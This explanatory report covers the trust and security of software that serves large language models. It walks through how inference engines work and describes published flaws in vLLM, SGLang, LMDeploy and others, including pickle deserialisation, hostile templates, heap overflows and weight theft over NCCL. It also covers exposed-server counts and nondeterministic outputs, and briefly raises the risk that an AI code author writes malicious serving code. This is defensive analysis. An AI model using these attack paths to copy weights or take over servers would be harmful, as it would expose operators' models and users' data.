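# Trust in the software that serves AI models

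## What software stands between a model and its users, and what does it mean to trust it?

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called weights. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them. To produce an answer, software has to load the weights into a processor, pass the user's text through them and turn the result back into words, a process called inference. The serving stack is all the software between the weights and the user, from the drivers that operate the chips to the public web interface. Its central part is the inference engine, which loads the weights, schedules requests and generates text. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are widely used open source engines, and large AI companies also run private ones.

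Whoever controls the serving stack can copy the model, read what its users write and change the responses they receive, even if the model itself has no faults. A model that behaves well in every test still reaches its users through a lot of ordinary code, which has flaws.

### The path of a request

Aleksa Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a single request through vLLM as the code stood in August 2025. Details differ between engines, but *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same parts in the five engines it covers.

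A user's message first reaches a gateway, a web server that checks the customer's credentials and passes the request on. A language model takes in one continuous text, so the software inserts the conversation's messages into a chat template, a fixed pattern with markers that show where the operator's instructions end and the user's turn begins. The tokenizer then splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. An error in the template or the tokenizer gives the model a different text from the one the user sent.

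When several copies of the engine run side by side, a load balancer picks one for each new request. vLLM scores each engine by adding four times the number of requests waiting to the number running, then picks the engine with the lowest score. An engine with three requests waiting and ten running scores 22. Another with one waiting and fifteen running scores 19 and gets the new request, although it has more requests in total.

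The request joins a queue inside the engine, which works in steps. At each step the scheduler selects requests, the GPU runs the model over them, and the engine appends the new tokens and checks whether any request has finished. The first pass over a request, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, and each later pass, called decode, processes only the newest token.

Decode can be so brief because of the KV cache. To produce a token, the model relates the newest position in the text to every earlier one, and for this it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The engine computes them once and keeps them. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and, for each layer of a standard model, sizes a block as follows:

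bytes per block = 2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number)

A model with 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number needs 65,536 bytes per layer for each block of 16 tokens. If the model has 32 layers, each block takes up 2 mebibytes, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.2 gibibytes of GPU memory. Memory is therefore scarce, and the engine allocates blocks from a shared pool and reclaims them when a request ends.

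Batching means running several users' requests through the model together. A decode step has to read all the weights from memory even to produce one token, so sharing each read among many users lowers the cost per user. In vLLM, the batch can change after every step as finished requests leave and new ones enter. The engine joins all the texts in the batch into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to restrict each request to its own tokens. Only tables and masks separate one customer's text from another's on that GPU, so the separation depends on the code computing them correctly.

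Requests share some state by design. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, and prefix caching lets a later request reuse the blocks that an earlier one filled. vLLM identifies each full block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. An operator can add a secret value, called a salt, to the first block's hash so that only requests with the same salt can reuse those blocks. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the serving stack a "security-critical boundary" because its code determines which requests share cached state and which customers occupy the same batch.

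The GPU does the arithmetic by running kernels, small programs that each carry out one numerical operation, such as a matrix multiplication. (These are unrelated to operating system kernels.) A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results many times per token through a communication library such as Nvidia's NCCL. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate servers, so each request's KV cache also travels over the network.

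Every pass ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary. The engine turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random, within limits that the customer can set. If the customer asked for a fixed format, the engine first rules out every token that would break it. vLLM leaves most of that work to outside libraries such as xgrammar. The loop repeats until the model produces an end marker, the text reaches a length limit, or a stop phrase appears. The engine then converts the tokens back into text, and the web server returns it.

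### The path of the weights

Before a model can answer requests, the serving software must load its weights from a file onto the GPU. The operator often converts the weights first by changing the file format, splitting them into parts for several GPUs, or quantizing them, which means storing each number with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the numbers, so the model that runs differs slightly from the trained model.

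At start-up, each vLLM worker process takes control of one GPU and checks that the GPU supports the number format and has enough free memory. The worker then builds an empty copy of the model's architecture and loads the weights into it. It may also compile the model into faster code. A trial run on dummy input shows how much memory remains, and the engine sets up the KV cache in that space. By default, it also records the sequence of GPU operations for common batch sizes so that it can replay the recording later instead of launching each kernel individually.

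Serving a model also involves the host machine's CPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that, with Nvidia's H100, a process on the CPU launches the kernels that the GPU runs, and also handles the readable prompts, the tokenization and the model weights. That one program therefore has access to the data an attacker would want to steal.

### Who supplies each layer

The software in a serving stack comes from more than one organisation. Liu and colleagues selected five popular open engines, each from a different provider: vLLM from the University of California, Berkeley, llama.cpp from Ggml, DeepSpeed from Microsoft, MLC-LLM from Carnegie Mellon University and TensorRT-LLM from Nvidia. Each engine also depends on other projects with their own maintainers.

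| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Receives requests and returns answers | FastAPI, Uvicorn |
| Cluster software | Spreads the service over many machines | Kubernetes, Dynamo |
| Inference engine | Schedules requests, manages the KV cache, generates tokens | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, TensorRT-LLM |
| Numerical framework | Expresses the model as operations on a chip | PyTorch, JAX |
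| Kernel libraries | Carry out single operations quickly | FlashInfer, FlashMLA, DeepGEMM |
| Communication libraries | Move data between GPUs and servers | NCCL, DeepEP, Mooncake |
| Drivers and compilers | Operate the chip itself | Nvidia's CUDA software and its counterparts for other chips |

LMSYS's *Infer-forge*, an account of development work around SGLang, describes a single workspace that holds the engine and seven such projects. Each project has its own history and release schedule, but one improvement in serving may depend on changes to several of them at once. According to the account, one incompatible version is enough to invalidate a result.

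Large laboratories disclose far less. Glenn Lockwood has pieced together from scattered public statements that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Kubernetes, apparently uses JAX, and keeps a user's session on one server so that the KV cache is available there. Kubernetes and JAX are open-source projects, so a stack that uses them is only partly private, and a flaw in a shared library can affect both open and closed services.

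One laboratory may also need several stacks. In a video for investors, extracts of which the developer Simon Willison published in November 2026, Anthropic described how it trains and serves Claude on four chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic said each chip needs "its own tailored software stack and inference stack". Claude ported or wrote almost all the kernels for AMD, the newest of the four. According to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, the company manages this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", with software that directs work to whichever chip suits it best. Two requests to the same model may therefore run through different kernels, compilers and drivers. Anthropic may add a fifth option, the chip described in The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, and OpenAI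 and Meta are also developing in-house chips.

Anthropic presented this diversity as a source of resilience when it still named only three platforms, and it does help keep the service running. But it also makes the weights harder to keep secret, because a thief needs a flaw in only one stack. Suppose, for illustration, that each stack has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let a thief copy the weights. The chance that at least one of four stacks has such a flaw is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Shared code would make the chances less independent, which lowers this figure but lets one flaw affect several stacks at once.

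### Three properties

"Trust" here covers three separate properties, and a stack can have one without the others.

Confidentiality means keeping the weights and the users' prompts and answers private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties with an interest in this. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the users and the cloud company, the user wants to hide the prompts from the model's owner and the cloud company, and the cloud company wants to assure both that it can see neither the weights nor the prompts.

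Integrity means that the output is what these weights should give for this input. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists cloud administrators and other customers on the same machines among those who might influence results as well as spy on them. Because the engine draws tokens at random, integrity requires each token to come up with the right probability. Speculative decoding, a common way to save time, can meet that standard. A faster method proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The engine keeps a proposed token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the faster method did. Otherwise, the engine keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the faster method's, so a token with probability 0.3 under the large model and 0.5 under the faster method is kept 60 percent of the time. After a rejection, the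 engine draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so that the overall probabilities match those of the large model alone. Serving software can fail silently in many ways. For example, an error in that correction would make the probabilities wrong but leave the text fluent.

Zhao and colleagues add that a request's output should depend only on its own prompt and on any sharing the operator has explicitly configured. This condition matters whenever strangers share a GPU.

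Availability means that the service answers in reasonable time. Designers often leave it out. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting models on phones and similar devices, excludes attacks that only stop the service because they do not expose the model. That is reasonable for a design meant to prevent theft, but a hospital or bank that depends on the answers would need a different design.

### The trusted computing base

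The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Security engineers call these components "trusted" because the claim depends on them, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on them. Designers therefore try to keep the set small.

The inference engine is part of the software that must be trusted because it multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights, which, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Disk encryption protects the weights only until the engine loads the model, and network encryption protects a request only until the server reads it. Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models need.

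Special hardware can reduce how much software users must trust besides the inference engine. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. TZ-LLM uses one to exclude the device's main operating system, its applications and its full accelerator driver from the trusted computing base, which still includes the inference framework, a small secure operating system and a reduced driver. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial cloud service that likewise keeps the inference server inside the protected boundary, together with the prompts and responses. The hardware protects the engine only from outside access, so users must still trust the engine itself.

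Some definitions don't mention the engine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the weights, the system prompt, the sandboxes in which agents run tools, and the stores of secrets and private documents. It treats the model as a black box, with the engine as an unnamed part of it. This simplification does little harm for questions about agents, but it would hide the component that matters most for questions about theft or altered output.

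The trusted computing base also depends on which property is being claimed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator holds the key to the data, so programs on the host forward encrypted data they cannot read. Those programs are outside the trusted computing base for confidentiality but remain in it for availability, because they can stop forwarding the data. The code that runs on the accelerator stays in the base for all three properties.

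### Where failures come from

The most visible danger is a hostile client. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with no special privileges, who sends well-formed requests through the documented interface as any customer could. The attacker may try to slow down other users or interfere with their answers. At worst, the attacker takes over the server and runs their own programs on it.

An attack can also come from a malicious model file, without any client sending anything. Operators download models from strangers, and the engine must parse whatever the file contains. Deserialisation, which turns stored bytes back into program objects, can itself be dangerous. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, allows a file to run code as it loads.

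A poisoned dependency is compromised software that the engine needs to build or run. An attacker who controls one small library reaches everyone who installs it, and the attacker's code then runs with the engine's access to weights and prompts.

Accidental bugs can cause failures without an attacker. Liu and colleagues collected 929 such bugs from the public records of five engines. They argue that the engines are prone to error because they use elaborate optimisations to save memory and time, and because they must support many models on everything from server clusters to phones. A bug may also do no harm for years until a hostile client exploits it.

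Finally, the author of the code, human or AI, may be careless or intend harm. Unlike a poisoned dependency, an author has legitimate access to the project, so a bad change goes through the same review as a good one. SoK advises treating a language model as an "untrusted code generator" and checking what it writes before it runs. The advice concerns agents that run commands, but it applies at least as strongly to a model that writes the kernels of a serving stack.

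A flaw found in published software usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A companion scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can reach it over a network, needs no account and needs no help from a victim, and if an attack would do more damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score does not measure how likely an attack is or how many servers run the affected version. Flaws in a laboratory's private engine seldom receive a CVE because outsiders neither see nor install that code, so CVE counts provide much more information about the open engines than about the private stacks behind the largest commercial models.

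## How do attackers take over an inference server?

Attackers break into inference servers in largely the same way they break into other web servers. They usually want remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on a machine over a network. An attacker who runs code with the inference engine's permissions can copy or change the weights, prompts and answers.

Published flaws let attackers take over an inference server in four main ways: through harmful images and videos, unsafe messages between the server's own processes, harmful model files, and management functions left open to anyone who can connect. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on some of these flaws only on a test machine. Other flaws can be exploited in a default installation. Real attackers have already exploited a few, which security engineers call exploitation "in the wild".

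### Hostile images and videos

Many models accept images and video as well as text. A request to vLLM can contain a link to a video, which vLLM downloads and turns into frames for the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) describes how vLLM passes the file to OpenCV, an image-processing library that relies on a bundled copy of the video library FFmpeg. Attackers have long studied media decoders, which interpret complicated files from strangers and are mostly written in languages that let a faulty program write outside the memory reserved for it.

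CVE-2026-22778, which the vLLM project published on 2 February 2026, combines two flaws. One is in the decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also be used for video frames. The flaw involves files that store brightness at full resolution but colour at half the width and height, so each colour layer needs only a quarter of the space. A malformed file can make the decoder write the brightness layer into the memory reserved for a colour layer. Three quarters of the data then spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite values that determine what the program runs next. Programmers call this a heap overflow because it happens in the heap, the pool of memory a program draws on as it runs.

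To exploit the overflow, an attacker has to know where useful code is in memory. Operating systems make this hard by loading a program's parts at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomisation. vLLM undermined this defence by leaking a memory address. When a client sent an invalid image, the image library Pillow produced an error message containing the address, and vLLM returned the message to the client. The address is a fairly predictable distance from a standard system library, so an attacker could use it to estimate where that library was.

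According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needs from about four billion to about eight. At one guess per second, the attack would take about eight seconds instead of more than a century. Wrong guesses also tend to crash the process, so an operator would probably notice billions of crashes but might overlook eight.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* says it is rated critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any help from a victim. Only servers that run a video model are at risk, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). But a default vLLM installation requires no login, and setting an API key does not help, because an attacker can send the harmful file through a route where it takes effect before the server checks the key. The published advisory describes a working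 attack, but neither Red Hat nor GitLab reports one against a real server.

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the problem. Companies that build products on vLLM then had to issue their own fixes, which took longer. According to NVD's change log, Red Hat added more security updates to the record on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the advisory.

### Unsafe messages between processes

An engine's worker processes constantly exchange requests, settings and results, and much of this software is written in Python. The sender turns Python objects into bytes, and the receiver deserialises the bytes, which means turning them back into objects. Python's built-in tool for this, pickle, is popular because it handles almost any object without preparation.

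Python's pickle format is dangerous because its bytes contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can make Python call a function with particular arguments. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands. Python runs the command while it is still reading the message, before the receiving program can inspect the result. The attack requires no memory corruption or guessing, because pickle is designed to call functions this way. Formats like JSON avoid the problem by describing only data, such as text, numbers and lists.

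In 2024 Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its Llama models, accepted pickled messages over a network without checking who had sent them. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Meta switched to JSON in October 2024. Oligo then searched other engines, found nearly the same code in five of them, and published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

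| Engine | CVE number | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format, June 2025 |
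| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None in Oligo's report | None |

Some of the vulnerable code was clearly copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed the same logic from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for the other engines. The Hacker News calls the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack the root cause, but Oligo names no file copied from it into vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. Developers at different companies may have independently chosen the same convenient function. Either way, a person who finds the flaw in one engine knows what to look for in the others.

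The repairs also differ in strength. After Meta's and Modular's changes, a message can no longer contain instructions to run. Nvidia kept pickle and added an authentication code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, so an attacker who obtains the key can still take over the receiver. The Hacker News notes that vLLM never fixed the old engine, so an operator who returns to it would bring back the flaw.

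In May 2026, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which mediates between people who find flaws and those who maintain the software, published three new flaws in SGLang. One of them, described in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), is another connection that unpickles whatever arrives, this time in the part of SGLang that generates images and video. CERT/CC states that this connection is open to the network by default. Antiproof, which found the flaw, reports that the default setting accepts connections only from the same machine, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide overrides it. An operator who follows the guide is therefore exposed in either case.

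The May note also covers pickled code that arrives through the public interface. Some customers want to adjust the model's token scores with their own rule, for instance to ban certain words. SGLang lets a client send such a rule as Python code in an ordinary request. The server rebuilds the code with dill, an extension of pickle that accepts more kinds of object, without checking the sender or the content. This flaw, CVE-2026-7304, has a severity score of 9.8.

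The feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving two popular open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) points out that the on/off setting does not check who is using the feature, so once an operator turns it on for one trusted user, anyone who can reach the server can send it code. SecureLayer7 found no fix in any SGLang release up to June 2026.

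Sources disagree about which servers CVE-2026-7304 affects. CERT/CC writes that all three flaws require SGLang's image and video generation mode, but Antiproof lists only the switch and a reachable server as conditions for this one. SecureLayer7 traced the faulty code through the ordinary text-generation path, which supports Antiproof's account. If Antiproof is right, many more servers are at risk.

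### Hostile model files

Partly because pickle is dangerous, the field has moved towards weight formats that store only numbers. But a model a stranger publishes on a site such as Hugging Face contains more than weights, and some of the rest can also run code.

One part of a model file that attackers can exploit is the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model. GGUF, a file format common among people who run models on their own machines, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops, and an engine has to execute the template to fill it in. Jinja2 offers a sandboxed mode that restricts what a template can do. Without the sandbox, a template can call ordinary Python functions, including those that run operating system commands.

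SGLang left out the sandbox in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. To exploit it, an attacker publishes a GGUF file with malicious code in its template, and a victim downloads the file and loads it in SGLang. The code runs only when someone sends a request to the reranking function and SGLang fills in the template.

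SGLang was at least the third project with this kind of flaw. The Hacker News reports that the Python package for llama.cpp had one in 2024 and that vLLM fixed one in late 2025. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC before publication, but the project eventually accepted a community member's fix, according to the cloud security company Wiz.

A vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-41523, disabled a security check whenever an operator started Python in optimised mode. A model's configuration file can name an activation function, a simple mathematical operation that the model applies to its intermediate results, and vLLM loads the corresponding code. To prevent abuse, vLLM checked that the name began with the prefix for PyTorch's standard neural network components. The developers wrote this check as an "assert" statement, which is meant for catching programming mistakes during development, and Python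 removes all such statements in optimised mode. Without the check, vLLM would load whatever code an attacker's configuration file named.

The flaw is harder to exploit than NVD's phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" suggests, though the phrase is accurate. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026), the victim has to load the attacker's model, run Python in optimised mode, and use a cross-encoder, a type of model that scores pairs of texts. These conditions help explain the flaw's score of 7.5. The SGLang template flaw has a score of 9.8, the value for a flaw that needs no action by a victim, although someone has to load the file in that case too.

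Version 0.22.0 of vLLM fixed the flaw. Positive Technologies warns that about 20 other places in vLLM call the same loading function, which does no checking of its own. A developer who passes it a name from an untrusted file would reintroduce the flaw.

### Open management functions

Inference servers have administrative functions that, depending on the engine, let an operator load new weights, delete models, read the server's settings or disconnect one machine from another. These functions are dangerous if the server accepts commands from anyone who can connect, because an attacker can then use them as their developers designed them, without needing a harmful file.

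On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang, most of which attackers can exploit without logging in. The most serious for a model's owner is CVE-2026-15978. If the operator has set no API keys, anyone who can reach the server can use two of its functions to make it broadcast the model's weights through the communication library NCCL. An attacker who connects as a recipient obtains the complete model.

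Stealing a model's weights might not take long. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 minutes. The transfer might well be slower in practice, and an operator who limits outgoing traffic could notice or stop it.

Setting a key does not always help, because of another flaw described in the same note. If the operator has set only an administrator key, the function that reports the server's settings also returns the server's API keys and information about the file that holds its encryption key. An attacker can then log in as a legitimate user.

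Three of the other flaws let an attacker run code. The first is in the function that adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a task. SGLang checks the pickled data this function receives against a list of banned functions, but the list omits some dangerous ones that an attacker can use. The second occurs when SGLang updates model weights from a downloaded file and falls back to the unsafe pickle format. The third depends on an optional debugging tool. The remaining flaw lets a client use image links in requests to read the server's files and reach other machines on its network.

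No fixes existed when CERT/CC published the note, and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. CERT/CC recorded that the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, although SGLang still used pickle by default. SGLang therefore still had flaws closely related to those Oligo had reported eight months earlier, in November 2025.

### How many servers can attackers reach?

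Most of these attacks require a connection to the server, so the number of servers open to the internet matters. The most careful count covers Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole range of standard (IPv4) internet addresses almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 10,473 exposed Ollama servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last.

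Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server can use its computing power and delete its models. By default, a direct installation accepts connections only from the same machine. But the standard instructions for running Ollama in a Docker container open it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to change the default setting by hand. Hou, Han and colleagues, who studied 15 serving frameworks, also blame insecure defaults and configuration mistakes for exposed model services.

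Other counts are far higher, partly because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses over the year, more than nine times the number active on the last day. About a quarter of these appeared on a single day and half on five days or fewer, so a total over months is much larger than a daily count. Their scan also covered only Ollama's usual port. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier survey that found 10,600 servers, reports that more than a quarter of instances use a different one. A newer, broader survey by Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, though many of those tools are not inference engines.

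Oligo reports "thousands" of ZeroMQ sockets, the kind of internal connection behind ShadowMQ, open to the internet. Its scan identified them by how ZeroMQ starts a connection, which does not show whether the program using the socket also uses pickle. Oligo says some clearly belonged to production inference servers but does not say how many. This report has no comparable count of vulnerable vLLM or SGLang servers, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their Ollama figures to other engines, which have different defaults.

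Servers also often remain vulnerable long after developers fix a flaw. Xu and colleagues took five flaws that Ollama's developers had already fixed and tracked the servers that still ran an older version. By the end of the study, 0.43 to 2.90 percent had upgraded at the same address, and 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. Some operators of the missing servers may have put them behind a firewall or upgraded them at a new address, so the true rate of repair could be higher. New servers also kept appearing with versions that were already outdated. An old version number does not prove that an attack would succeed, since some flaws depend on particular settings.

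### How soon do attacks follow?

The best-documented case of a fast attack involves LMDeploy, an engine from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Like vLLM, it downloads images from links that clients send. Affected versions did not check where a link led, so an attacker could make the server connect to machines inside the operator's network that the attacker could not reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5.

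Such a flaw is more valuable to an attacker when the engine runs on a cloud machine, because the machine can request temporary credentials from an internal metadata service. These credentials may give access to stored models and training data. An attacker who obtains them through the engine may be able to keep using them without it.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a deliberately vulnerable LMDeploy server that the security company set up as a decoy. The first attack arrived 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed the flaw's advisory on its main page. No public attack code existed at the time. The attacker sent ten requests over eight minutes. They tried to obtain cloud credentials, searched for databases on the machine, tested whether it could connect to outside systems, and tried a management function that disconnects parts of a cluster.

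Sysdig measures the twelve and a half hours from the advisory's later listing, but LMDeploy's maintainers had already published it on their own project page on 18 April, three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out the earlier period because project pages are hard to monitor in bulk, though a determined attacker could have been watching this one. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the later listing, so it could not have seen any earlier attacks.

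The Hacker News (2026) reported active exploitation in the wild. A real attacker did use the flaw outside a laboratory, but the target was a decoy, and nobody has shown that the attacker broke into a real LMDeploy server. Sysdig also argues that AI models speed up such attacks because, if an advisory is detailed enough, attackers can use it as a prompt for writing attack code. That is plausible, but Sysdig gives no evidence that this attacker used an AI model.

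Evidence of real attacks is stronger for the software around the engine. Censys reports that attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The LMDeploy flaw was not in that catalogue when Sysdig published its account. An attacker who takes over LiteLLM can get the operator's keys for all of those providers.

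| Flaw | Does it work by default? | Strongest evidence of attack |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 (vLLM, video) | Yes, if the server runs a video model | Working attack in the advisory |
| ShadowMQ (several engines) | Only if the attacker can reach an internal connection | Oligo's recorded demonstrations on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server |
| CVE-2026-7304 (SGLang, code in requests) | No, but the documentation recommends the setting for two models | Public attack code |
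| CVE-2026-5760 (SGLang, chat template) | No, a victim must load the file | Demonstration |
| CVE-2026-41523 (vLLM, vanishing check) | No, it needs optimised mode and a hostile model | Description in the advisory |
| CVE-2026-15978 (SGLang, weight theft) | Yes, if the server is reachable and has no API keys | Description by CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-33626 (LMDeploy, image links) | Yes, if the server runs a vision model | Real attacker, decoy server |
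| CVE-2026-42208 (LiteLLM gateway) | Attack needs no login | Exploited in the wild |

The lack of known attacks on most of these flaws is only weak reassurance. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), CISA recorded a demonstration but no real attack for the SGLang template flaw, 34 minutes after the flaw was published. Arawa's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) shows a similar entry of "none" for the SGLang request flaw on the day it was published, before SecureLayer7 described public attack code. Neither entry covers any later attacks. A thief who copies weights through a normal server function may also leave few signs.

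### Do private networks protect the large laboratories?

A sceptic could reasonably object that most of these cases concern careless operators of open software. A large AI company keeps its engines on a private network behind a gateway that checks every customer, and may run an engine that no outsider has seen. These precautions rule out some of the attacks.

If the gateway is the only way in from the internet, outsiders cannot call SGLang's management functions or send pickled messages to an internal socket. A gateway can also delete unexpected fields from a request, which would stop the attack on SGLang's custom scoring rules. A laboratory that serves only its own models has little reason to load a stranger's GGUF file, although a cloud company that runs models for its customers may have to. We can therefore learn little about the largest commercial services from the servers Xu and colleagues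 counted.

A company that accepts images or video as input can still receive a harmful file from an ordinary paying customer. The gateway can check the account and the size of the file, but some program eventually has to decode it. If that program runs on the same machine as the engine, a flaw in it could expose the weights and other customers' prompts. Decoding the file in a separate, restricted environment would reduce the damage. Requests without a harmful file can also trigger faults in the engine.

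A private network gives less protection against server-side request forgery, because the attacker's request enters through the public interface and the server then connects to the internal machines itself. The network also doesn't stop someone who is already inside, whether a dishonest employee or an attacker who got in through a poisoned software package. If the internal machines unpickle every message they receive without checking it, someone who controls one machine could take over many others.

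Keeping an engine private makes its flaws harder to find but does not remove them. Private engines may also contain open components. Oligo cites SGLang's project page, which lists xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS among its adopters. Outsiders cannot tell from the list which versions these organisations run, what they have changed, or whether any of their main products run on SGLang. Outsiders also have little information about which media decoders the large laboratories use, whether their internal processes check who is sending a message, or whether anyone has ever broken in through such flaws.

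## Can the serving software give wrong answers without anyone noticing?

Serving software can go wrong without an attacker, a crash or an error message. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before engineers found the causes.

Such faults are hard to notice because a language model's output varies even when everything works. The engine usually draws tokens at random, so two different answers to the same question aren't evidence of a fault. An operator can turn off the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the engine always choose the token with the highest score. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although it should always get the same one.

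### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

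Real processors keep more digits, but their sums can still depend on the order of addition. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰ gives either 0 or 0.1, depending on the order. The company also added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different results.

Thinking Machines disputes the explanation engineers often give for variation in a model's answers, which is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. It ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. The kernels that produce a model's answers also normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the server is processing exactly the same requests.

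The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. When a batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. Customers can't see how many other people are using the server, so to them the rounding seems to vary at random. Servers that use CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

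These tiny differences matter when two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the responses differed more as they continued.

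The number and type of GPUs can also change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. A rounding difference near the start can change the later steps and sometimes the conclusion.

Thinking Machines removed the variation with "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 tokens in a request's KV cache into four parts of 250, or into some other number of parts, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256 tokens and puts the remaining 232 in the last part. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

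Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its normal kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, which Thinking Machines had not optimised heavily. vLLM now has a batch-invariant setting, but operators pay for every GPU, so the slowdown gives them a reason to leave it off.

Without that setting, engineers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Thinking Machines warns that when a test fails narrowly, engineers may be tempted to blame rounding and raise the tolerance. A real fault may then pass the test. The same problem affects tests of AI-written kernels and attempts to check a server by recomputing its answers.

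### What users report

The study of 929 bugs by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how often engines fail without crashing. They randomly sampled 958 of the 2,488 bug reports that the engines' developers had closed by 1 December 2024, then removed 29 that were not engine bugs or contained too little information.

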